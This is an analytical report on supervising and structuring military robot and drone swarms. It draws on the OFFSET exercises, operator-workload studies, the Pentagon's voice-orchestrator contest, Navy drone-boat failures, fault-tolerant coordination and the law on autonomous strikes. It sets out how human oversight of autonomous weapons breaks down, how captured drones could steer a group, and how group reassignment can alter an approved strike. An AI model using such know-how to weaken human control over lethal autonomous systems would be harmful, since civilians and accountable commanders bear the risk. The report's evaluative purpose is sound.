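DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested large groups of robots in six field exercises at urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the team led by Raytheon BBN at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team used small quadcopters and wheeled ground robots that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They had to gather information in a mock town, find a high-value target and secure it. Coded tags represented civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived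 it.

The supervisor, called the swarm commander, worked in a room with no view of the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots and what they had found. The commander loaded a mission plan the team had written beforehand, triggered its phases one by one, and then ordered further "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. A central program, the dispatcher, could pick robots that were close enough and had the right camera, and the robots planned their own routes.

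In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. By this report's definitions, it was teamed autonomy with a good deal of central planning. It was not swarming, because either the commander or the dispatcher assigned robots to each task.

### What overloaded the commander?

Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these measurements into a score, with 60 or more counting as overload and 25 or less as underload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7 about every ten minutes.

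Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) reached the overload threshold, and these were concentrated in a few periods. On 16 November, the team tried to impress distinguished visitors by launching every working robot at once, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. Launching so many robots together caused congestion. The commander would normally have given blocked robots time to find their own way out, but intervened early because visitors were watching, which meant more orders and more work. After the visitors left, the share of estimates in the overload range fell to about 5 per cent.

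The next day's shift suggests that the number of robots contributed less to overload than whether they responded to orders. The longest overload of the study, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came when the team had 30 simulated robots and was struggling with a faulty communications network and restarting its software. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated robots carrying out orders, and the estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

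The commanders' accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose robots because it sometimes mixed real and simulated ones. He had to pick simulated quadcopters individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. At another time, the positions on his display were at least half a minute out of date, and he described the team as "flying blind". Both commanders found it tedious to place a ground robot within Bluetooth range of a tag. In each case, the commander went back to directing individual robots, the situation the fan-out formula describes.

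Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and they show that one person could give the orders for a group of this size over shifts lasting hours. But only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system. The figure of 100 is the number of robots used, including simulated ones, rather than the number moving at the same time. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and 103 robots after the team added 30 simulated ones. Most of the quadcopters' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

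The 3 per cent figure for workload is also rough, and could be wrong in either direction. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload, taken from a model of a person supervising one large drone. That value stayed the same however crowded the screen became, yet one of the commanders considered visual demand the biggest part of his workload. Stress probably made the physical part of the estimate too high.

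One person gave the orders, but many others changed batteries, watched for safety, and walked through the launch area to revive neutralised quadcopters. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper by an OFFSET team, describes the team's five human roles. The commander followed the mission on a screen but didn't direct the robots. An operator turned the plan into tactics, a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the robots, and people in the other two roles worked in the field. As with Ukraine's one-operator groups, an army can't work out how many people it needs from the number of machines per operator.

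### Watching, trusting and catching mistakes

A commander also has to notice when something is wrong. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours that flocked according to Reynolds's rules. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to report its colour and rate the workload.

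Adding or removing two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy. People were less accurate after an increase of eight or more than when the number stayed the same, and slightly more accurate after a decrease of that size. Workload tended to stay high after small decreases, as if people were still recovering from the larger group. After small increases, it tended to be lower than usual for that number of drones.

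This matters when a group gains or loses drones. An operator who takes over a colleague's eight drones at once may miss things that she would notice if they came to her two at a time. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could also use large changes to "shock" operators out of the lingering workload. That may be reasonable when a group shrinks, but a large increase would reduce accuracy. The differences were modest and, as the researchers acknowledge, the task was artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone. They also cite earlier work to argue that the number of drones a person can manage depends on the task. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

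Software can take over most of the monitoring, but people may then become worse at noticing its mistakes. The National Academies call this the automation conundrum. The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on and be able to take over. In the related "lumberjack effect", more automation improves performance while everything works, but people come to depend on it more, which can make failures worse.

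Suppose ten drones each make one decision a minute. If 10 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the pilot catches 80 per cent of the errors, she misses 12 an hour. Better software reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, but because she now expects few mistakes, she catches only 30 per cent of them and misses about four an hour. The better software is still safer overall, but a commander can't count on the pilot to catch the remaining errors, because she misses 70 per cent of them.

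Transparency could help, because a pilot who can see why a drone chose a route can more easily spot a bad reason, but reading explanations takes time. If each explanation adds 5 seconds to a 15-second interaction, the fan-out of five falls to four. Explanations are worth that time only if they prevent enough mistakes or let the pilot leave the drones alone for longer.

To measure these effects, researchers would have to plant errors in the drones' decisions, vary the number of drones, the error rate and the explanations, and count how many errors people catch. In OFFSET, communications failed and the dispatcher made poor choices, but nobody varied these faults systematically. The study also had no all-human team for comparison. A fair comparison team would search the same town in the same time, with as many people as the robot team needed, including those who changed the batteries.

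### Two drones for each fighter

A fighter pilot also has to fly her own aircraft, so she can give her drones only part of her time. As Air Force Secretary, Kendall used a planning figure of two CCAs for each crewed fighter. The fan-out calculation suggests that even two would be demanding, although OFFSET's figure was a hundred. Two drones that each need 15 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone would take up 40 per cent of the pilot's time. If she could spare only a tenth of it during a fight, each drone would have to operate alone for 285 seconds at a time, or nearly five minutes.

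Kendall's simulator results suggest that the drones are useful, but they don't establish how many a pilot can supervise, because a pilot could win with drones she hardly looked at. A better test would give the same pilots zero, two, four and six drones in separate runs, and record what they missed as well as whether they won. Two drones per pilot is plausible, but it also needs a test in which a pilot directs two real drones while flying a real fighter and dealing with threats.

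### Giving orders in plain English

The Pentagon hopes that speech will make large groups of machines easier to direct. In January 2026, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which works with commercial technology companies, partnered with the Navy and the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). They wanted software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into actions by many kinds of vehicles. Companies that failed any of a series of increasingly difficult sprints would drop out.

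Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs DAWG, wants people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that any service member should be able to do this without a specially trained pilot for each drone.

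The announcement doesn't prescribe a technique, but language models are the obvious candidates because they can handle wording that nobody programmed in advance. The model would turn a spoken order, such as the earlier one about the convoy and the bridge, into data that mission software can use: a search task, a location, a boundary and a deadline. Other programs could still choose the drones, plan their routes and fly them.

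Ordinary checks can catch some errors in the translation, such as a deadline that has already passed. Other errors produce a valid order that isn't what the pilot meant. If there are two bridges, the model may choose the wrong one. If she says "stay north of the road unless the convoy has crossed" and the model drops the last part, the drones will stay north even after the convoy has crossed. The display could draw the order on a map before the drones act on it, but then she has to check the map.

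Speech also shortens only part of each interaction. Suppose the pilot spends 10 of the 15 seconds in each interaction understanding the situation and 5 giving the order. Even if speaking took no time, fan-out would rise only from five to seven. The pilot may also already be talking to other people. OFFSET's commanders talked constantly with their own team, and both said this added to their work. During the longest overload, the speech part of the workload estimate was often in the overload range too.

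TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI entered the contest, which was due to last six months. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal was among the successful ones. No winner or test results have turned up since. Useful results would include how often the software misunderstood orders over a noisy radio, how often people noticed the errors, and whether they directed more vehicles by voice than they could with a map and a menu.

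### Launching, tracking and judging

Launching is the easiest part of directing a large group. On the visitors' day, OFFSET's commander loaded the plan at 10:00 and launched the first wave within seconds. Because the planning was done earlier, the same few actions could have launched twice as many robots, given enough space and batteries.

Keeping track of them afterwards was much harder. The highest workload estimate of that shift came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest overload lasted more than three and a half minutes and came as the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. Software could have counted them, and a better display would probably let one person keep track of more robots.

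Judging the robots' decisions is a different kind of work, and OFFSET hardly tested it. A robot that read a tag correctly could look up what the tag stood for, so the commander didn't have to decide whether someone was a soldier or a civilian. Adams and colleagues expect that real image recognition, which makes mistakes and has to report its confidence, could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and broken links.

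Donovan has promised that the human will always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The National Academies' less ambitious definition of on-the-loop control applies to systems that work too fast, or in too great a volume, for people to keep up. Nobody expects the supervisor to intervene before an error, but she may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

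Which of these describes a given group depends partly on whether the pilot has time to judge each proposal. Suppose each drone proposes a target once every ten minutes, and the pilot needs one minute to compare the image with the map and the positions of friendly troops. She can judge proposals from at most ten drones, and only if the proposals never arrive together and she does nothing else. With a hundred drones, she would have six seconds per proposal.

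## How does each structure fail?

A supervisor with six seconds per proposal can't rescue a group from every fault, so the machines have to withstand most faults without help. How well they do this depends on the cause of the fault as well as the group's structure. If a ridge blocks the radio, a coordinated group may lose nothing, while a collaborative group may do the same job twice. A map error can ruin the mission for either group.

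### When the group splits

With working links, the auction gave area 1 to drone A, area 2 to B and area 3 to C, for a total of 14 points. Suppose a ridge cuts A off from B and C before the three exchange any bids. A bids 9 on area 1, receives no higher bid and keeps the area. On the other side of the ridge, B bids 8 on area 1 and C bids 7, so B takes area 1 too. C then takes area 2, for 3 points, and no drone photographs area 3. If a second photograph of area 1 earns no points, the group scores at most 12.

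Only radio contact has failed in this partition, and each drone has agreed with every drone it can reach. If A comes back into range early enough, its bid of 9 beats B's 8, and the group returns to the original plan within a few rounds. The partition does lasting harm only if it continues until the drones no longer have time to change course.

If the partition begins after the auction, B and C know that A has area 1, but not whether A is behind the ridge or has crashed. They can keep the plan or hold a new auction for all three areas, and either choice could be wrong. The table shows the group's score in each case.

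| Choice by B and C | A is still flying | A has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | 14 | 5 |
| Hold a new auction | 12 | 11 |

If *p* is the chance that A has crashed, the old plan scores 14 − 9*p* on average and the new auction scores 12 − *p*, so the new auction is better once *p* exceeds 25 per cent. Because *p* rises the longer A stays silent, a designer can convert this threshold into a waiting time. If drones behind a ridge usually reappear within two minutes, B and C might wait three minutes before they bid again.

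A stricter group could prevent conflicting plans by letting only a majority of its original members change the plan. B and C could then reassign the areas, but A alone could not. To prevent a clash over area 1, A must also leave it at a time B can predict. The drones could agree before take-off that every assignment expires after five minutes unless a majority renews it. A would then leave area 1 on schedule, and B could take it safely as long as their clocks agreed. However, A might have to leave just when it is well placed to photograph the area. If four drones split into two pairs, neither pair has a majority, so nobody can change the plan.

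A partitioned group must choose between waiting for agreement and acting on plans that may conflict. Acting makes sense when a conflict would only produce a duplicate photograph, but waiting is wiser if two drones might enter the same narrow valley from opposite ends.

A coordinated group with fixed routes avoids this choice, but it can no longer receive corrections. A swarm may split, as Reynolds's simulated flocks did, with each part still following its local rules. If only ten drones in a hundred have the destination, a random breakaway group of five has a 58 per cent chance of including none of them, and a group of 20 has about a 10 per cent chance. A group without the destination may wander until its batteries run low. In a team, the machines may lose contact with the person who sets the goal and have to rely on arrangements made before take-off.

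### False information from one member

A drone that keeps sending false data can be harder to deal with than one that stops transmitting. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list jamming, spoofing and hijacking among the risks to a swarm's connections in hostile environments. A captured drone, or one with a failing computer, may send different data to different neighbours. Engineers call this an arbitrary or Byzantine fault, because they make no assumption about what the faulty drone will send.

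Without signed messages, three drones can't reliably handle even one such fault. Suppose A reports "area 2 is clear" to B and "area 2 is under cloud" to C. When B and C compare messages, C tells B that A reported cloud. B would receive the same two messages if A were working and C were misreporting what A had sent, so B can't tell whether A or C is faulty.

A fourth drone, D, makes a majority vote possible. Suppose A sends "clear" to B and C but "cloud" to D, and each of the three then forwards the message it received to the other two. Each ends up with two copies of "clear" and one of "cloud", so all three choose "clear". If A is working and C is faulty, B and D each still have two correct copies and one false one.

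In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* arbitrary faults without signed messages. Ten drones can tolerate three faulty ones if messages arrive reliably and the network has enough separate paths. This protection also uses radio time, since a single report among four drones takes nine messages, three from the reporting drone and six forwarded copies.

Signatures reduce the number of members needed. If no other drone can forge A's digital signature, B and C can compare the two signed versions and prove that A sent conflicting messages. But a captured drone still has its signing key, so it can sign a false report and send the same one to everyone. The others may then agree that A has photographed area 1 when it hasn't.

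An auction is vulnerable in the same way. A captured drone could bid 1,000 for area 1, win it and fly elsewhere. The agreement procedure would still work, since every drone would hold the same list of winners. To catch the false bid, the other drones need outside evidence, such as the winner's position or a small copy of its photograph, before they cross area 1 off their lists.

For a quantity such as the convoy's position, drones can use a filter called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). By ignoring extreme values, it limits how far a drone that never changes its number can pull the others. In each round, every drone takes these steps:

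1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. Among those higher than its own, it discards the *f* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*.
3. It does the same with the *f* lowest of those below its own.
4. It averages the remaining numbers with its own.

Suppose five drones can all communicate with each other, and one is faulty. The four working drones estimate that the convoy is 10, 12, 13 and 17 km along the road, and the faulty one always sends 60. With *f* = 1, all four discard the 60. The drones at 12, 13 and 17 also discard the 10, because it's the lowest number they receive. After one round, the working drones' estimates are 13, 14, 14 and 14 km, and they then converge on 14 km.

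The working drones' estimates averaged 13 km, so the filter made the group's result 1 km less accurate. The error could be larger if the drone that reported 10 km was the only one that had detected the convoy turning back. W-MSR can't distinguish a false number from a correct but unusual one. It guarantees only that the working drones' final value lies within the range of their starting values, here 10 to 17 km. A faulty drone that sends plausible numbers can still pull the result towards one end of that range.

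W-MSR also needs a dense network. If no working drone has more than *f* faulty neighbours, the network is dense enough when, for any two groups with no drones in common, at least one drone in one of the groups has at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. With *f* = 1, five drones that can all reach each other meet this condition, but a ring doesn't because each drone has only two neighbours.

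Without enough links between groups, the filter can keep them from agreeing. Suppose five drones start with a value of 10 km and another five with 17 km. Each drone is linked to every other drone in its own group and to one drone in the other. With *f* = 1, every drone discards the single value it receives from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though all ten drones are working properly. Ordinary averaging would have brought all ten to 13.5 km.

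The other structures are vulnerable in different ways. In a coordinated group with fixed routes, no drone acts on another's messages, so a false report from one member does little harm unless it reaches the planner. A swarm whose members respond to each other's movement could follow a captured drone even if every radio message were signed. A few captured drones could presumably steer the swarm, as informed animals steered the groups in Couzin and colleagues' simulations. A boundary that every drone checks with its own sensors would limit how far the captured drones could lead the others. In a team, the pilot may notice that a report makes no sense, if she has time to check it.

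### Faults that every member shares

Majority votes and filters work only if most members are sound, and spare drones help most when drones fail independently. Suppose each of three drones has a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own. The chance of losing all three is then 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a bad software update disables the whole group, that risk rises to about 2.1 per cent. Using thirty drones would reduce it only to about 2 per cent, because the update would still disable them all.

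The US Navy's drone-boat trials in 2025 included two failures of this kind. In May, the Navy was launching 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore the next morning. The boats used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software.

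The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a follow-up report four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that "several" uncrewed vessels, apparently these, had needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It added that it fails "a lot" because it runs thousands of tests a year, and that large integration events are the right place for such problems to surface. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anduril's chief executive also accused established contractors of "fighting dirty".

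In all the available accounts, boats stopped and needed a tow, and the company acknowledges a software fault. The accounts don't identify the fault or explain how it affected so many boats at once. A test event is a good place to find such a fault, but that doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about how the company and the Navy managed the risk.

Idling is a reasonable fail-safe behaviour for a single boat in open water, but a large group of idle boats can become a hazard to other vessels, as this one quickly did. Designers therefore need to test fail-safe behaviour for the whole group as well as for each machine.

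Boats with no faults of their own can also fail together if they depend on the same service. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen of the Navy's uncrewed vessels drifting off California and stopped operations for almost an hour. It's unclear whether the boats lacked the software to continue without a link or their operators had chosen to make them stop. A second link that didn't depend on Starlink would have helped in either case.

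Shared faults can cause the group's defences to reject the one member that is right. For example, false GPS signals might shift four drones' position estimates by 500 metres while a fifth drone finds its correct position by comparing camera images with a map. A majority vote would reject the fifth drone's position, and W-MSR would discard it as extreme.

Using different software or sensors on some drones reduces the risk that all of them fail together, but each version needs its own tests. It also helps only if the group has a way to judge which version is right, such as a landmark both can check. Such variety could have helped Golden Horde's first pair of bombs, which carried the wrong software, only if it had been in place before launch. A cheaper precaution is to update and launch one machine and check whether it responds before updating or launching the rest.

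### Sound rules that interact badly

A group can waste time even when every drone works properly and has correct data. Suppose B and C are about equally well placed to follow the convoy, with true scores of 5.0 and 5.1. Each drone recalculates its score every ten seconds, with a random error of up to half a point. If the job always goes to the drone with the higher current score, it will switch between them in nearly half of the recalculations, and both drones may keep turning round without getting closer.

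Engineers call this oscillation. One remedy is a switching margin, which lets a drone take over a job only if its score is at least, say, 1.5 points higher than the current holder's. Random errors can't produce a difference that large here, so they can't move the job. The group may then miss a real improvement of up to about 1.5 points, and perhaps a little more if errors hide part of it. A sensible margin is therefore slightly larger than the usual error.

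A swarm can oscillate even if its members don't exchange scores. If B and C are both over area 2 and each follows the rule "move towards ground that no neighbour is covering", both may leave for area 3 at the same moment. They detect each other there and both return. A short random delay before each move would usually let one leave while the other stayed.

Congestion can also cause failure. A route or radio link that works for one machine may not work for many, as OFFSET's mass launch showed. The Navy had a similar communications problem in April 2025, several months before the Starlink outage. The Defense Post's *Starlink Glitch Leaves US Navy Drone Boats Drifting* reports that exercises that month raised concerns about performance under heavy data traffic. Wilkins's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes the Navy's finding of "limitations under multiple-vehicle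 load".

If a link carries 20 megabits per second and each boat sends 2 megabits of video per second, ten boats fill it. Two more boats can delay or degrade everyone's video, even though testing any one boat alone would have found no fault. The boats could send small images until an operator asks for video, and reserve part of the link for commands. Staggering launches would similarly reduce crowding on routes.

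Coordinated groups are less prone to oscillation because they don't redivide their work, and a planner can check routes and radio traffic before launch. Their weakness is that one late drone may block the next, which may then block the one behind it. In a team, the pilot can settle a dispute between B and C with one order, but she can also make congestion worse by intervening too soon, as OFFSET's commander did.

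### Between the person and the machine

Some failures happen because a person's understanding of who is in control doesn't match how the machine is operating. On 23 June 2025, a drone boat overturned the support boat towing it out of a marina in California, a spokesperson for the Navy's information-warfare command confirmed to DefenseScoop.

The fullest account of the cause is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The drone boat was a GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft) running software from L3Harris, a defence contractor. Its engine was in neutral and its autonomy mode was off, as the safety plan required until it was far enough out to sea. The mode then came on, with a rule to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects. The GARC sped off with the towboat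 still attached, so it presumably could not keep that distance. It crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.

The captain had no way to take control. The GARC then turned back towards the overturned boat at speed, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat pulled him out. The incident lasted three minutes, and he escaped without serious injury.

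According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris replied that the operator didn't work for the company and that its software had shown it could control a mix of uncrewed craft. The reply doesn't explain why one accidental message could disable such an important safeguard.

Manson's account shows unclear authority, a missing means of takeover and a misunderstood mode. The towboat captain was in danger but couldn't send commands to the boats, and the person who could was on the dock. The operator had accidentally unlocked the autonomy mode, and no prominent display warned the people on the water that it was active. The Navy's programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats show their mode clearly. Both are good remedies, but Manson mentions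 no stop control that would have let the towboat captain intervene.

The following month, two drone boats built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies collided during another test off California. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave before it rode up.

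The collision is well established, but its cause is not. The only public explanation for it comes from one anonymous source with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both the collision and the capsizing came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This account fits the investigation's finding on the capsizing. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the incidents.

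Reuters also reported, citing two people, that the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Reuters doesn't say that L3Harris's software was controlling either boat in the collision, so the pause isn't evidence that the software caused the crash.

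A software glitch can explain why the first boat stopped, but not why the second failed to avoid it. The second boat may not have detected the first, its avoidance software may have been off, or a person may have been steering. Each possibility would need a different remedy, so "software failures and human error" is too broad to show how to prevent another collision.

It may also have been too late for anyone to take over. A manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds in the FleetScape study, and a boat at 15 metres per second covers about 570 metres in that time. A supervisor can't be the main protection against a collision a few seconds away, so the boat needs to stop or turn by itself.

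The Navy has since used GARCs in the conflict with Iran, but this doesn't show that the problems of 2025 are solved. Jeans (2026) reports that the wider effort had fallen behind schedule, and that another failed test in the Middle East had left one boat inoperable, according to a single source. A Navy spokesman called the GARC "an emerging capability" and declined to comment on the setbacks.

A group that reallocates its own tasks can also override a person's orders. Suppose the pilot sends C to area 2 because she wants its better camera there. If the drones treat her order as an ordinary assignment, B may outbid C a minute later and take over area 2. The software should mark her orders as fixed until she releases them. In a coordinated group, people more often cause problems before launch, as in Orlando. A swarm can lose cohesion if the pilot sends a second command before the swarm has settled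 after the first.

### Are decentralised groups more robust?

Karam and colleagues point out that decentralised groups avoid dependence on a central controller but typically rely on communication and negotiation between robots. Whether they are more robust depends partly on the shape of their network. Suppose ten drones communicate only through one of them, which acts as the planner. If the group loses one drone at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that it's the planner. If the ten drones instead form a line without a planner, each linked only to its neighbours, losing any of the eight in the middle splits the group, so the chance of a split is 80 per cent.

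A ring survives any single loss, but two random losses split it 78 per cent of the time. With a planner at the centre, two random losses remove the planner only 20 per cent of the time. The decentralised groups are more likely to lose their connections in these examples, although their surviving parts can still make plans. However, an enemy wouldn't choose targets at random, and would attack the planner first if radio traffic revealed it.

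Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge decentralised control to be generally more resilient, and central control, which is simpler, to be more predictable. They call these assessments relative and base them on research into the designs, not on trials. They also note that a centrally controlled group's resilience depends on what share of its members can take over as controller. If all ten drones in a group carry the planning software and agree on an order of succession, an enemy has no single planner to destroy. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* argues that self-healing swarms are generally more robust than human-machine teams because the remaining members can redistribute the work. But those members can help only if they have the right sensors, enough fuel and a way to learn that another member is missing.

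We found no public test from 2025 or 2026 in which centrally planned and decentralised groups faced the same jamming or the same losses. The Starlink outage shows what can happen when a group loses a central link, but no decentralised group took part for comparison. According to Manson, the people behind the Navy's boat tests were not yet comfortable sending a boat into a scenario that required it to coordinate with other vehicles. Those trials therefore provide more evidence about launching, towing and communications than about how well boats could divide work under attack.

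Combat evidence doesn't settle the matter either. CSIS describes V2U drones that scatter under fire and regroup, which suggests some resistance to losses, but it gives no success rate. Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine cut many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent, and that its redesigned Ghost X later met new standards in US government tests under electronic attack. Both claims are about individual aircraft, and Anduril gives no figures for the later tests. Reuters reports that Ukraine's most successful sea drones are mainly remote-controlled, so a force can win important battles without decentralising its drones' decisions.

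The case for decentralisation is strongest when the enemy can find and destroy a planner but can't break most of the links between members. Against heavy jamming, a group that negotiates by radio may do worse than one with a good fixed plan. A fair test would run centralised and decentralised software on the same drones over the same areas. The testers would remove random drones in some runs and the most important drone in others, then jam the operator's link and finally the links between drones. They would record how many areas each group photographed, how much work it duplicated and how long it took to recover.

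Until such results exist, a commander can at least prepare for the failures most typical of each structure.

| Structure | Cause | First sign | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | Lost link to the planner | Corrections stop arriving | Machines carry out an outdated plan | Expiry times and rules for abandoning a task |
| Coordinated | Wrong data in the plan | Every machine has the same position error | The whole group goes to the wrong place | Check the plan against an independent measurement |
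| Collaborative | Partition | One or more members fall silent | Duplicated and missed tasks | Waiting times, majority rule or expiring assignments |
| Collaborative | False data from a member | Its reports don't match its position or other evidence | The group agrees on a false fact or a bad plan | Signatures, filters and outside checks |
| Collaborative | Oscillating assignments | A task keeps changing hands | Wasted time and fuel | A switching margin |
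| Swarming | Split | Parts of the group move away from each other | Parts without informed members wander | More informed members and a fixed time to return |
| Swarming | Captured members | The group turns without a command | An enemy steers the group | A boundary that each member checks for itself |
| Swarming | Congestion or simultaneous moves | Members bunch up or repeatedly change places | Blocked routes and uncovered ground | Staggered launches and random delays |
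| Teamed | Loss of a shared link | Many machines lose contact at once | The group stops or drifts | A second kind of link and agreed actions for silence |
| Teamed | Unclear authority or wrong mode | A machine moves or stops unexpectedly | A person takes over too late, or can't | A visible mode, a physical lock and a stop control for people nearby |
| All four | Common software fault | Several machines show the same fault | Spare machines fail too | Staged updates and launches, and some variety in software |

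## Who decides to use force, and who answers for the result?

Most of these failures waste time or lose machines or photographs when the drones are unarmed. If A, B and C carried weapons, the same failures could kill people nobody meant to attack. Suppose the convoy in area 2 consists of three enemy ammunition trucks, and the pilot wants them destroyed. People or software must make at least six decisions: where to attack, what kind of target to attack, which particular target, when, with which drone, and whether to call the attack off. The table shows who normally makes each one.

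| Decision | Coordinated | Collaborative | Swarming | Teamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A person, before launch | A person | A person, through a boundary or group command | A person |
| Kind of target | A person | A person | A person, through the members' rules | A person |
| Particular target | A person or planning program, before launch | The machines, from those a person has allowed | Whichever machine reacts to it | A person, sometimes on a machine's proposal |
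| Timing | The plan | The machines, within limits | The machines | A person, or a machine within its role |
| Which machine | The plan | The machines | Nobody; it depends on which one is near | Usually a person |
| Calling it off | A person with a working link, otherwise preset rules | A person with a working link, otherwise the machines under preset rules | A person whose signal reaches the members, otherwise preset rules | A person with a working link, otherwise rules agreed before take-off |

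Real weapons depart from this pattern. Brimstone missiles are coordinated, but in the mode used for targets the crew can't see, each missile finds its own target vehicle within an area that a person has chosen.

Of the six decisions, calling off an attack is the hardest to keep under human control. People can make the other five before launch, but to stop an attack because a bus has pulled up beside the truck, they need a working link at that moment and enough time to look.

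### Approving a goal and approving a target

A pilot who approves a strike on a truck can see an image of it, knows roughly what the weapon will do, and can check who is nearby. If she instead approves a goal, such as "let no ammunition cross the bridge before 18:00", she is approving strikes on vehicles that haven't arrived yet. Software will decide whether a tractor with a covered trailer counts as an ammunition truck.

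Small error rates then add up. Suppose the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and 50 civilian vehicles reach the bridge. On average it would attack one, and the chance of at least one attack is 64 per cent if the errors are independent. A person checking 50 images would also make mistakes, but she could stop after the first mistake.

Approving a goal isn't necessarily careless. If the bridge is inside a closed military base, there may be no civilian vehicles to mistake for military ones. The pilot then judges the place and the time limit, and she needs good evidence about who uses the bridge.

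### What the law requires of people

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the main duties: attackers must tell civilians from combatants (distinction), avoid causing excessive civilian harm (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

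Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives fuller versions of the rules on proportionality and precautions. Its proportionality test compares the civilian harm that attackers expect with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. The precautions include verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it accepts the basic rules as customary law.

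None of these rules requires a person to approve every target, but people still have to make the judgements the rules call for. Proportionality is especially hard to delegate to a machine because military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. The advantage can also disappear during the mission, for example if the target is an ammunition shipment and the unit waiting for it surrenders. A drone can count the people in an image, but it can't account for the surrender unless somebody sends it that information.

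A commander is responsible for the attacks she orders. She can also be criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This second rule is hard to apply to drones because a drone can't commit a crime. A case against the commander would have to rest on her own decisions or on a crime by a person under her command. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no court convicts anyone.

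### How a group can change an approved strike

Suppose the pilot approves an attack by drone B on the second truck at 13:10. B's warhead is dangerous within about 15 metres, and the truck will be on an empty road. Jamming then cuts the pilot's link, and B's engine fails. Drones A and C can still communicate, so they hold an auction to reassign B's target, and C wins.

C's warhead is dangerous within 50 metres, so it endangers 11 times as much ground. C also arrives ten minutes later than B would have. The truck, moving at 10 metres per second, has travelled 6 km in that time and is now passing through a village.

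The area, the kind of target and the truck itself are all as the pilot approved. The group has changed only the drone and the time, but the attack was acceptable because of the original drone and time. If a partition also prevented A and C from reaching each other, both might attack the truck, and the second explosion would endanger people without any further military advantage.

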